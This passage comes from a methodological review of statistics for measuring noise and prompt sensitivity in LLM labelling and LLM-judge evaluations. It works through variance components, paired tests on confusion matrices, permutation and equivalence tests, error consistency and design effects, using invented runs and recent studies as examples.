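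For uncertainty, the models ranked the calls similarly but used different parts of the scale, so a fixed cut-off would select very different numbers of calls depending on the model. The specificity ratio, which is the number of names, dates, amounts and similar items divided by the number of words, did worst although it has the most explicit rule. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth to more than twice the true number. Using the true word counts raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47, so researchers should use ordinary software for such arithmetic.

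In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) crossed runs, prompts, models and temperature. Three LLM judges labelled 141 model responses as safe or unsafe, using five prompts and eight runs per combination. Messing wanted to estimate the average safety score, so differences between responses also counted as error, because a different sample of responses would have given a different average. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and interactions between judges and responses or prompts accounted for another 29.1%. Prompt wording on its own and rerun noise each accounted for less than 0.5%.

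In Messing's projections, reruns would have helped little. Three judges and three prompts without reruns would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one prompt, at nine times the cost. The full design would cost 120 times as much as the cheapest one and cut the standard error by only about another 5%.

Labelling more texts doesn't reduce the error from prompts and judges either. In another of Messing's tests, LLM judges compared pairs of chatbot answers, and the target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. With 100 comparisons, the ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one prompt included the target reasonably often. With 2,000, it did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result from that one judge and prompt.

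Prompts matter much more in other settings. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of output, nearly as much as the choice of model (41%). But those prompts were different strategies for eliciting ideas, and generating ideas is a more open-ended task than labelling.

### The strategy-research protocol

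Camuffo and colleagues report the largest shifts in this literature, with small design choices moving results by 12–85 percentage points. That range mostly reflects changes to the task, including the change of viewpoint that produced the 85-point shift. Asking which business plan was better written, instead of which was more likely to succeed, moved the result by about 13 points, as did adding that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a plan.

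Their one test of paraphrases gave smaller but still substantial effects. Restructuring the question's clauses shifted the result by 8 to 28 points compared with the other phrasings, while substituting synonyms shifted it by a statistically insignificant 3 points.

All of these comparisons had the models repeatedly judge a single pair of business plans. The results therefore show that wording can change a judgement greatly on one item, but not how often it does so across a corpus. With only one item, the variation due to texts cannot be estimated and an agreement coefficient has little meaning. The average kappa of 0.026 among six models is almost no guide to how well they would agree on a varied set of plans, and Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge that kappa is not strictly defined for this setting.

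The proposed protocol is more useful than the headline figures. Under it, researchers set the numbers of paraphrases, repeated samples and models in advance. For a single label per text, the minimum is three paraphrases, ten samples and one model, and the recommendation is three to five paraphrases, 20 samples and two models. The suggested temperature for measuring the variance across samples is about 1. Once the rules for combining labels are settled, a single draw at temperature 0 can supply the final labels.

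If real variance components resembled the ones Kishore simulated, using that many samples for the final labels would be inefficient. The minimum design takes 30 calls per text and would reach a generalizability coefficient of 0.85. Five paraphrases, two models and 20 samples would reach 0.92 with 200 calls per text. Three paraphrases on three models, run once each, would also reach 0.92, with nine calls.

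### Fixed or random models

These calculations treat the models as a random sample from all the models a researcher might have used. If the researcher cares only about the three models at hand, the models are treated as fixed, and part of the text × model component counts as signal. In Kishore's example, with four prompts and three models, this raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to how these three models rate the texts.

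Researchers disagree about whether to treat models as fixed or as a random sample. Boustanifar and Mansouri treat their seven models as draws from a wider population when they calculate dependability. Messing's statistical model treats judges as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately, but its intervals still allow for generalizing to new judges, so they are too wide for anyone interested only in the original panel.

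Treating models as a random sample is hard to defend when they are closely related. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, treated seven AI raters of Chinese essays as a random sample, although four were versions of ChatGPT. Models with similar training can share mistakes, which makes the coefficient higher than it would be with independent raters. The safest course is to report the coefficient with models treated as random and as fixed, and to state which claim each supports.

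### Few prompts and yes/no labels

A variance estimated from three models is extremely uncertain. In Kishore's example, the interval for the model component runs from 0.020 to 4.136. With the other components held at their estimates, the dependability coefficient of a single configuration could be from 0.19 to 0.70. The generalizability coefficient is estimated more precisely because it uses only components that involve texts, and the example has 120 texts. But its narrow intervals depend on the assumption that all models depart from the common ranking by similar amounts, and one unusual model would violate it.

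Estimates are also imprecise when a study uses few prompts. In Zhu's simulated studies with three phrasings, the dependability coefficient for the same judge ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 (the 5th and 95th percentiles). Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons under three types of prompt, then split the variance in how far the ratings were from the pupils' actual learning gains. Models accounted for 7% of that variance (interval 2–18%) and prompts for 2% (interval 0–58%).

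Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases that experts have checked for equivalence. The check matters because one bad prompt can dominate the result. For a multiple-choice benchmark, Messing excluded a prompt that lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, which had caused many answers to be cut off. With that prompt excluded, prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Including it and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

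The method also assumes an interval scale, on which the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. Numbering Support, Neutral and Oppose from 1 to 3 would impose an order and equal steps that the categories may not have. Researchers can instead code each category separately as 1 for yes and 0 for no, but then a text's rerun variance depends on its probability of a yes. This variance is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, whereas the standard model assumes the same variance for every text. The formulas also describe the average of the codes, which is the share of configurations that returned yes, so they don't directly predict the reliability of a majority vote.

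A logistic model, which works with the log-odds of a yes, suits such data better. When Messing refitted the multiple-choice results this way, differences between questions still accounted for the most variation, but the prompts' share rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. The ranking of components may therefore be more trustworthy than their exact sizes. For three or more unordered categories, the disagreement calculation avoids the problem because it never turns labels into numbers.

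A pilot should therefore have more prompts and models than the final job, with two runs of each configuration. If results vary more between models than between prompts or runs, adding a model will help more than adding reruns. If one prompt's results stand out from the rest, its wording needs checking before those results are included in any average.

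## Testing whether a confusion matrix has changed

Variance components show whether prompts or models matter more overall, but not which errors became more common after a change of prompt. To find that out, a researcher can compare the confusion matrices of two runs. Because both runs labelled the same texts, the comparison can use each text's pair of labels as well as the totals. It has four steps:

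1. Measure how far each row of the matrix moved.
2. Cross-tabulate the two runs' labels and test whether the flips mostly go one way.
3. Test within each reference class whether the second run lost more correct labels than it gained.
4. Compare the changes with those between reruns of a single prompt.

The invented runs serve again as the example: A and B used the same prompt, and C used a reworded one.

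### The distance between matching rows

Let aₖ and cₖ be the shares of one reference class that runs A and C gave the label k. The total variation distance between the two rows is

½ Σₖ |aₖ − cₖ|.

From A to C, the share of Oppose texts labelled Oppose fell by 8.3 points, the share labelled Support fell by 0.7 and the share labelled Neutral rose by 9.0. Half the sum of the absolute changes is 9.0 points.

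| Reference label | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Oppose | 0.7 points | 9.0 points |
| Neutral | 0.5 points | 7.0 points |

The distance between two rows is the smallest share of the class that must have changed label to turn one row into the other. The actual share is usually larger because opposite flips cancel. For example, changing the labels of two Oppose texts would be enough to turn A's row into B's, but 16 texts switched between correct and incorrect.

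*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026), which compares the output of whole language models, favors total variation distance partly because it is easy to interpret. A common alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can be infinite when one run puts a text in a confusion-matrix cell that the other run leaves empty, which often happens with rare confusions.

The distance can't be negative, so noise alone pushes it above zero. In a class of 20 texts, one changed label moves it by five points. The distance measures the size of a change, and a separate test has to show whether that change is larger than noise.

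### Which way the labels flipped

The second step ignores the reference labels and counts how many posts moved from each label to each other label. The earlier calculation of these counts assumed that no post switched between Support and Oppose, but here we assume that four did in each comparison.

| Flip | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Support to Oppose | 2 | 2 |
| Oppose to Support | 2 | 2 |
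| Support to Neutral | 13 | 43 |
| Neutral to Support | 13 | 8 |
| Oppose to Neutral | 13 | 48 |
| Neutral to Oppose | 11 | 11 |

If only rerun noise is at work, a flip in one direction is as likely as its reverse. Bowker's test checks this for every pair of labels. The manual for Stata's *symmetry* command gives the statistic as

Σ (nᵢⱼ − nⱼᵢ)² / (nᵢⱼ + nⱼᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of texts that moved from label i to label j and the sum covers each pair of labels once. With K labels it has K(K − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, minus one for each pair with no flips. From A to B the statistic is 0.17 on 3 degrees of freedom (p = 0.98). From A to C it is 47.2 (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰).

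Each pair's contribution shows where the change happened. The Support/Neutral pair contributes 24.0 to the second figure, the Oppose/Neutral pair 23.2, and the Support/Oppose pair nothing. The rewording moved posts from both Support and Oppose into Neutral but did not make the model confuse Support with Oppose more often.

The Stuart–Maxwell test checks only whether the total number of texts with each label changed. Its statistic is d′V⁻¹d, with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where d lists the differences in the label totals (leaving out one label, since the differences sum to zero) and V is their estimated covariance matrix. The statistic is 0.15 from A to B and 47.2 from A to C, almost the same as in Bowker's test, because nearly all the asymmetry is a net movement into Neutral.

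The two tests can also give opposite results. If 30 posts moved from Support to Oppose, 30 from Oppose to Neutral and 30 from Neutral to Support, with none going the other way, each label's total would stay the same. The Stuart–Maxwell statistic would be 0 and Bowker's would be 90. A researcher who reports only the share of each label needs the Stuart–Maxwell test, while one who will analyse the texts behind each label should use Bowker's too. Software can make it unclear which test was run. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python library, R's function for McNemar's test runs Bowker's test on tables larger than 2 × 2.

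In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), three LLMs read incomplete medical cases and chose whether to decide, ask for more information or defer. Pairs of models disagreed on 33.5% to 61.5% of choices, and the models also used the three options at different rates (Stuart–Maxwell statistics from 46.6 to 93.2 on 2 degrees of freedom). The standard test assumes independent items, but several choices could come from one case. The intervals for disagreement accounted for this dependence by resampling whole cases. It probably makes no difference to the test here because the statistics are so large, but a researcher who splits documents into segments before labelling them faces the same problem with much weaker results.

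Neither test uses the reference labels, so both can miss changes in recall. Suppose that the predictions for 30 Oppose texts changed from Oppose to Neutral and the predictions for 30 Neutral texts changed from Neutral to Oppose. The flips balance, so both statistics are zero, but Oppose recall has fallen by 10 points and Neutral recall by 7.5.

### Tests within a reference class

McNemar's test avoids this by looking at one reference class at a time. If b texts went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the statistic is

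(b − c)² / (b + c)

on 1 degree of freedom. Texts that both runs got right, or both got wrong, don't count. The b + c texts that do count are called discordant.

| Oppose texts | Correct labels lost | Correct labels gained | McNemar statistic | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 9 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| A to C | 32 | 7 | 16.0 | 0.00007 |

The exact p-value comes from treating each discordant text as a coin flip. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses McNemar's test to compare detectors of AI-written text, follows the common convention of using the exact version when there are fewer than 25 discordant texts. Otherwise, it uses a continuity-corrected version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. The correction would lower the statistic from 16.0 to 14.8.

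McNemar's test also does not detect texts that moved from one wrong label to another. To test the whole row, including the error profile, a researcher can run the Stuart–Maxwell test on the cross-table for that reference class alone.

The usual test for two proportions treats A and C as separate samples of 300 Oppose texts, which wastes most of this information. It gives z = 2.2 for the same fall in recall, compared with 4.0 (the square root of 16.0) for the paired test, because it counts differences in difficulty between posts as noise.

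*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can matter on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When a model that solves about half of them is compared with another model, the gap needed to reach p < 0.05 is 11 points if the comparison is unpaired, about 8 if it is paired, and only 2 to 4 if it is paired and the scores are averaged over many runs.

### Why a binomial interval overstates rerun noise

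The ordinary binomial formula, applied to a single run, overestimates how much a cell of the confusion matrix varies across reruns.

Suppose that text i in a class of n texts has probability pᵢ of landing in a given cell on any run, and that runs label texts independently. The variance of the cell's count across reruns is then

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ. The first term on the right is the binomial variance. The second is never negative, so rerun variance never exceeds the binomial value, and it equals that value only if every text has the same probability. At the other extreme, if every text always gets the same label, the rerun variance is zero whatever the recall.

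Two reruns are enough to estimate the left side. The probability that two runs disagree about whether text i belongs in the cell is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the number of discordant texts estimates the variance. Runs A and B had 16 discordant Oppose texts, which gives a variance of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.8 texts, or 0.9 points of recall. The binomial formula gives a variance of 63 and a standard deviation of 7.9 texts, or 2.6 points.

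The difference matters most for moderate changes. If a rewording lowered Oppose recall from 70% to 65%, the drop would be 15 texts, almost four times the standard deviation of the difference between two reruns, which is about four texts (√16). A researcher who relied on the binomial interval around 70% might still attribute the drop to chance, because 65% is at the edge of that interval.

Counting text-level flips also works better than comparing totals. Recall differed by only two texts between A and B, and that difference alone would suggest a standard deviation of 1.4 texts, half the estimate from the flips. Wang likewise notes that the usual estimate, the standard deviation of a few overall scores, can be quite inaccurate, and that using question-level results makes it much more accurate.

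The formula assumes that the labels of different texts vary independently. If something affects a whole run at once, such as a model update, the labels can change together and the variance can exceed the binomial value.

### Twenty runs on one set of medical articles

Real reruns show the same pattern. Aronson, Machini and colleagues (2023), in *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models into Genetic Variant Assessment*, tested whether GPT-4 models could help a genetics laboratory read the literature. The current version of the paper covers runs up to February 2024. The test set was 72 articles, each paired with one genetic variant. A first prompt asked the model to look for functional evidence, meaning experiments on what the variant does. If the model found any, a second prompt asked it to classify that evidence as pathogenic, benign, or intermediate/inconclusive.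 Geneticists and genetic counsellors supplied the reference labels.

The team had assumed that one run of the test set would be enough, but the results varied, so they ran GPT-4 Turbo 20 more times, five times on each of four days, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. The last column of the table shows the binomial standard deviation for one run, calculated from the number of articles in each class.

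| Measure | All 20 runs | Standard deviation between runs | Binomial standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: evidence present | 92.2% | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Recall: evidence absent | 92.0% | 3.9 points | 5.4 points |
| Recall: pathogenic | 90.0% | 6.1 points | 8.3 points |
| Recall: benign | 88.0% | 4.4 points | 11.0 points |

The runs varied less on all four measures than the binomial formula predicts, but still enough to affect a decision about using the system. Precision for benign evidence (which the paper calls positive predictive value) averaged 76.6% with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. The model called only about ten articles benign in each run, so one changed label could move the figure by several points. Precision for the "no evidence" label, which matters if a laboratory wants to skip those articles, averaged 86.3% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

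The evidence for drift is much weaker. Aronson and colleagues found that recall for functional evidence and precision for its absence shifted between December 2023 and late January 2024, while precision for its presence changed less. But they ran GPT-4 Turbo only once on each of two days in that period, and they upgraded their software and fixed the seed between the two runs. They relied on plots rather than a formal test, and acknowledge that rerun noise could explain the shifts. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. The practical advice is more durable. A summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, recommends running a test set several times and then monitoring performance over time.

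### Reruns as a noise baseline

Researchers often use McNemar's test to compare two configurations, with one run of each. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of programs that fix software bugs, did this but noted that the test treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't show how much a repeated run would differ. The study therefore repeated some of its configurations. The test still has some use with single runs, because its null hypothesis allows for the flips in both directions that independent rerun noise produces. But it can't show whether the second run was typical of its prompt, or whether something shifted the whole run.

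With reruns, the researcher can compare the change with the noise. Oppose recall fell by 25 texts from A to C, which is 6.3 times the standard deviation of the difference between reruns (four texts), if run C's prompt is no noisier than run A's. McNemar's z was only 4.0 because its variance comes from all 39 discordant texts between A and C, including those that the wording moved. The rerun comparison tests whether rerun noise could explain the fall on these 300 texts, while McNemar's test addresses the harder question of whether recall would also fall on other texts like these.

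*DecoyCount* (2026), which tests how models count things in images, ran every model three times in every condition and calculated the standard deviation σ of the scores. It counts two single runs as different only if their scores are more than 1.96σ√2 apart. Three repeats of one configuration give a very unreliable σ, so it pooled the variance over 18 combinations of model and condition, which gave a σ of 0.70 points and a threshold of 1.93 points. However, the noisiest combination (a Kimi K3 one) varied 13 times as much as the quietest (a GPT-6 Astra one), so a single threshold is too strict for some models and too lenient for others.

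A baseline from a single pair of runs is also uncertain. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that 5.37% of 4,116 answers changed between two runs, but the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 10.88%. The paper notes that its figure is one draw of the difference between two runs and assumes that nothing shifted a whole run. In the invented data, a 95% interval around the 16 discordant texts runs from about 9 to 26. Even at 26, the fall from A to C would be 4.9 standard deviations.

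Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested whether reversing the numbering of the labels changed individual labels more often than a baseline rerun did. Ten models rated the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, with worked examples in the prompt. At temperature 0.7, each model ran the same prompt twice and then a version with the numbering reversed. The researchers recorded whether the rerun and the reversal each changed a sentence's label, then compared the two with a one-sided McNemar test.

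| Model | Labels changed by a rerun | Labels changed by reversal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% | < 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% | 0.067 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 13.5% | 15.5% | 0.298 |

Reversal changed significantly more labels than a rerun did for six of the ten models. The gap was five percentage points for both GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only GPT-5.4's was significant, because its reruns were less noisy. Wang and colleagues also tested the models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and found that reversal changed 8.5% to 19.5% of labels. They attributed all of these changes to the reversal because they assumed that greedy decoding is deterministic. Hosted services don't guarantee this, so a few of the changes may be rerun noise.

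Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three or more runs of one prompt and checks whether the number of correct labels differs between them. Gupta and colleagues used it on three runs of each combination of model and prompt. It is useful for detecting a run that differs overall, but like McNemar's test it misses changes that cancel out. To compare prompts, they used McNemar's test on the majority label from the three runs. Taking the majority removes some rerun noise, but the result then applies to a three-run vote rather than a single run.

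In an engineering post, the job-search company Indeed compared ways to bootstrap confidence intervals from several runs. It simulated a four-category classifier that was right 70% of the time, with five runs on each of 200 texts. Resampling texts and keeping all the runs of each chosen text gave 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time and averaged 5.9 points wide. Also resampling the runs within each text widened the intervals to 7.8 points, because it counted rerun noise roughly twice. Intervals from bootstrapping the majority label almost never contained the true accuracy, because a majority vote has a different accuracy from a single run.

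Indeed's simulation makes extra runs look more valuable than they usually are for labelling. The width of the interval with k runs, relative to one run, is

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k),

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, here of whether repeated labels of one text are right. The simulated ρ was about 0.025, so five runs more than halved the width. For the invented Oppose texts, ρ is about 0.87, and five runs would narrow the interval by only 5%.

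Studies of other tasks disagree about which source of noise is larger. Wang found that rerun noise usually exceeded text-sampling noise when comparing models on the same questions. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which bootstrapped the two sources separately for LLM judges, found the opposite. On one benchmark, 5 to 7 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models would remain indistinguishable even with a perfectly repeatable judge. Labelling short texts is closer to judging than to Wang's task, in which models wrote whole solutions. Solutions vary more than verdicts do, which is a likely reason for the disagreement.

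### Permutation tests

The formulas above rely on approximations that fail when cells are small, and no standard formula covers a statistic such as the largest row distance in a matrix. A permutation test handles both. If the wording makes no difference, each post's labels from runs A and C could just as easily have come in the other order. The test therefore

1. calculates the statistic for the real data
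2. swaps each post's two labels with probability one half and recalculates it
3. repeats the second step, say, 9,999 times
4. takes as the p-value the share of all 10,000 values, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

Among the Oppose texts, randomly swapping A and C typically gives a row distance of around two points, well below the observed 9.0. *Cheap Permutation Testing* (2025) describes the standard permutation test, which shuffles observations between two samples. With paired labels, the swaps must stay within each text, or the test loses the benefit of pairing. For sparse tables, Stata offers an exact version of Bowker's test based on the same idea, but it is slow on large tables.

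Swapping labels text by text assumes that flips on different texts are independent, so it can't rule out a shift that affected a whole run. A researcher with several runs of each prompt can instead shuffle which runs belong to which prompt, but this needs more runs than researchers usually make. With three runs of each of two prompts, the six runs can be split into two equal groups in only 10 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With four runs of each, there are 35 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. Alternating the prompts over time also helps, because if all the runs of one prompt came first, no test can separate the effect of a rewording from that of a model update.

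*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses a permutation test to catch such updates. It repeatedly records the log-probabilities a service gives for the first token of an answer and tests whether their distribution has shifted. The method could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of services, so undocumented changes do happen, but the test does not show whether they change labels.

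### Correcting for many cells

A confusion matrix with K categories has K(K − 1) cells that can vary freely once the row totals are fixed, which is 6 cells for three categories and 90 for ten. Testing each of the 90 at the 5% level would flag four or five on average even if nothing had changed.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm to the same level and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. With one McNemar test for each of the three reference classes, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.017, and the p-value for Oppose is 0.00007. Researchers scanning a large matrix for cells to read more closely may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which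 limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells instead of the chance of any false alarm.

A permutation test can include the correction for testing many cells. The researcher records the largest standardised change in any cell for each shuffle, then flags only the observed changes that exceed 95% of these maxima. This loses less statistical power than a Bonferroni correction because it accounts for the dependence between cells in a row, where a text that leaves one cell must enter another.

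The simplest way to reduce the number of tests is to choose in advance the few cells that matter to the study. For a project on public opposition, these might be Oppose recall and the Oppose-to-Neutral cell, with everything else treated as exploratory.

### Showing that labels have not changed

A non-significant result is weak evidence of stability because almost any change can be non-significant in a small sample. With 300 Oppose texts and the same share of discordant texts as between A and C, McNemar's test would miss a real five-point fall in recall about a third of the time.

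The SILICON method (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024, *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*) shows how this can go wrong. It is for choosing a substitute when a provider retires the model that labelled a dataset. Cheng and colleagues give several models the same texts and code each label as 1 if it matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. They then fit a logistic regression with an indicator for each model, clustering the standard errors by text because every text appears once per model. They treat a substitute as equivalent to GPT-4o if the 95% interval for the difference between the two includes zero.

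By this rule, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was equivalent to GPT-4o on all six main tasks. But on one of them, classifying the intent of customer-service messages, its kappa with the human labels was 0.19, against 0.34 for GPT-4o. The kappa and the regression aren't strictly comparable, because only the kappa gives partial credit when a text has several labels, but few researchers would consider GPT-OSS-120B a safe replacement for GPT-4o on this task.

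The rule is also easier to satisfy with small samples, since fewer texts mean wider intervals. If two models differed in correctness on 30% of 200 texts, a seven-point gap in accuracy would count as equivalence. The rule also uses only the rate of matches. Between runs A and C, overall accuracy fell by 12 posts, which is not significant however the changed labels were distributed (z is between 1.1 and 1.3). Under SILICON's rule, the two prompts would therefore count as equivalent even though Oppose recall fell by eight points and the Neutral share rose by seven.

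In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a margin, the largest change that would not matter. The null hypothesis is that the true change is at least that large, so the data must show that it is smaller. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. For Oppose recall from A to B, the interval runs from −2.9 to +1.5 points, which shows equivalence in recall with a margin of five points but not with a margin of two.

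*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) uses TOST to check whether replacing a human annotator with an LLM changes Krippendorff's alpha. It bases the margin on a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the variability between independent groups of human annotators. Smaller fractions make the test stricter. For reruns and rewordings, it may be better to base the margin on how large a change would alter the conclusions of the study that uses the classifier. If a three-point change in the Neutral share would alter the main finding, the margin should be below three points.

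Whether a substitute model has to be equivalent, or merely no worse, depends on its use. A non-inferiority test checks only that the new model isn't worse by more than the margin. In simulations for *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an LLM can replace human annotators, models better than the humans passed a non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time. They passed an equivalence test only 3.0% of the time, which is correct because they were better than the humans rather than equivalent to them. Non-inferiority is usually enough for labelling a new corpus. A study of trends over time needs equivalence, because even an improvement in accuracy partway through could look like a change in opinion.

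### How many texts the tests need

The sample size for a paired test depends on the share of discordant texts, D, as well as on the change in recall, δ. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of reference texts needed in the class is about

(1.96√D + 0.84√(D − δ²))² / δ².

When 13% of texts are discordant, as for Oppose between A and C, detecting a five-point fall takes about 406 texts. Doubling that share would roughly double the number of texts needed. An unpaired test of a fall from 70% to 65% needs about 1,377 texts per run. The last three rows of the table use one-sided tests at 5% and a margin of five points.

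| Goal, with 80% power | Texts needed in the class |
|---|---|
| Detect a five-point fall, paired | 406 |
| Detect a five-point fall, unpaired | 1,377 per run |
| Show non-inferiority, if recall is really unchanged | 322 |
| Show equivalence, if recall is really unchanged | 446 |
| Show equivalence, if recall really fell by two points | 890 |

The researchers behind *AltRA-Test* likewise found that equivalence takes substantially more texts than non-inferiority.

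These numbers count texts in one reference class, not in the whole sample. If 30% of posts are Oppose, a random sample needs about 1,350 posts to include 406 of them, or about 8,100 for a category that makes up 5% of posts. Oversampling the rare category reduces the amount of labelling and doesn't harm tests within a reference class, as long as the sampling doesn't favour easy texts. Bowker's test and the Stuart–Maxwell test combine the classes, so their results on an oversampled set apply to that sample and not to the corpus.

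## Whether repeated runs make the same mistakes on the same texts

Significance tests use the labels that changed between two runs, but most of the errors in the invented runs A and B did not change. Each run mislabelled 200 of the 1,000 posts, and the two runs gave the same label to 946. At most 800 of those shared labels can be correct, so at least 146 posts got the same wrong label twice.

For any number of runs, the share of texts that get the same wrong label every time is at least the total agreement rate minus the average accuracy. In *LR-Robot* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), LLMs read the abstracts of 1,000 finance papers and decided whether each paper develops or compares a model for pricing options. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer in all three runs for 96.8% of papers, and its accuracy was 82.9%. It therefore gave the same wrong answer three times for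 at least 13.9% of papers, about four-fifths of its errors.

### Always right, always wrong and unsteady

Across repeated runs, a model gets some texts right every time, some wrong every time, and others right only some of the time. In the ten-run study by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o got 44% of the college mathematics questions right in some runs and wrong in others. Labelling tasks usually have fewer texts with such mixed results.

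In the invented data, 54 posts changed label between A and B. Of these, 52 switched between right and wrong, and the other two went from one wrong label to another. Between A and C, 114 posts changed label, and 104 of them switched between right and wrong.

| Runs | Right in both | Wrong in both | Right in only one | Wrong in both if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 774 | 174 | 52 | 40 |
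| A and C | 742 | 154 | 104 | 42 |

Both pairs of runs share about four times as many errors as independent runs would. Even with the reworded prompt, the classifier repeated 154 of run A's 200 errors.

### Error consistency

Error consistency turns this overlap into one number. It is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each label is right or wrong, instead of on the labels themselves. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image-recognition networks with people. For two classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the overlap expected by chance is

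Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and the observed overlap Pₒ is the share of texts that both get right or both get wrong. The usual kappa formula then gives the error consistency.

Runs A and B have an observed overlap of 0.948 and an expected overlap of 0.680, so their error consistency is 0.84. For A and C, the figures are 0.896 and 0.673, which gives 0.68. When two runs are equally accurate, as A and B are, an error consistency of 0.84 is what would result if B copied A's success or failure on 84% of posts and had an independent 80% chance of success on each of the rest.

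Geirhos and colleagues found that the networks made very similar errors to one another, but that these errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. They treat shared errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to work the same way. The same caution applies to prompts, since two prompts can fail on the same posts for different reasons.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that error consistency still depends on accuracy. If one prompt is 80% accurate and another 60%, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 20% of texts, and error consistency cannot exceed 0.55. It is also undefined when neither classifier makes an error, so it is best to report the counts of shared errors next to it.

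### How much ten labels are worth

Researchers who label each text ten times often treat the ten labels as separate pieces of evidence. Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested that assumption for yes/no labels in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, which they have since revised with newer models.

The usual statistical approach is a latent class model, which treats each text's true label as unknown and estimates it from the text's labels across runs. In its simplest form, every truly negative text has the same chance ε₀ of a false yes on every run, and every truly positive text has the same chance ε₁ of a false no. This version also assumes that a text's labels are independent once its true label is known, so the number of yes labels in N runs follows a binomial distribution for each group.

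Zhang and Martinez replace the single chance with one for each text. For negative texts, they draw it from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, with parameters

ε₀s and (1 − ε₀)s, where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

The same applies to positive texts, whose average chance of a yes is 1 − ε₁. The average error rates mean the same as before, and the one new parameter, ρ, is the intraclass correlation between two labels of the same text. At ρ = 0, every text in a group has the same chance of a yes, and the model reduces to the binomial. As ρ approaches 1, each text's chance moves towards 0 or 1, so its labels become identical.

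The table gives the model's predictions for negative texts with an average false-yes rate of 15%, each labelled ten times.

| Intraclass correlation | Always right | Always wrong | Unsteady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.7% | under 0.001% | 80.3% |
| 0.5 | 63.2% | 2.3% | 34.5% |
| 0.8 | 77.3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |

All three rows have the same accuracy, 85%. Only the correlation determines how much of the error comes back every time.

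With N labels per text, the variance of the share of yes labels is larger than the binomial formula predicts by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (N − 1)ρ.

Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective number of independent labels. For the invented Oppose texts, where ρ is about 0.87, ten runs have a design effect of 8.8 and are equivalent to 1.13 independent labels. More runs cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or 1.15.

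Zhang and Martinez tested seven open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 250 items from VerifyBench. Each item contains a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a human judgement of whether the response agrees with the reference. They drew 150 items from a balanced split, where about half of the responses are correct, and 100 from a harder split, where 29% are correct (24% in their sample). Each model judged every item ten times with each of three prompts at temperature 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgements. The prompts were the benchmark's own, the same prompt with a request to rate the item's difficulty, and a version without the reference answer.

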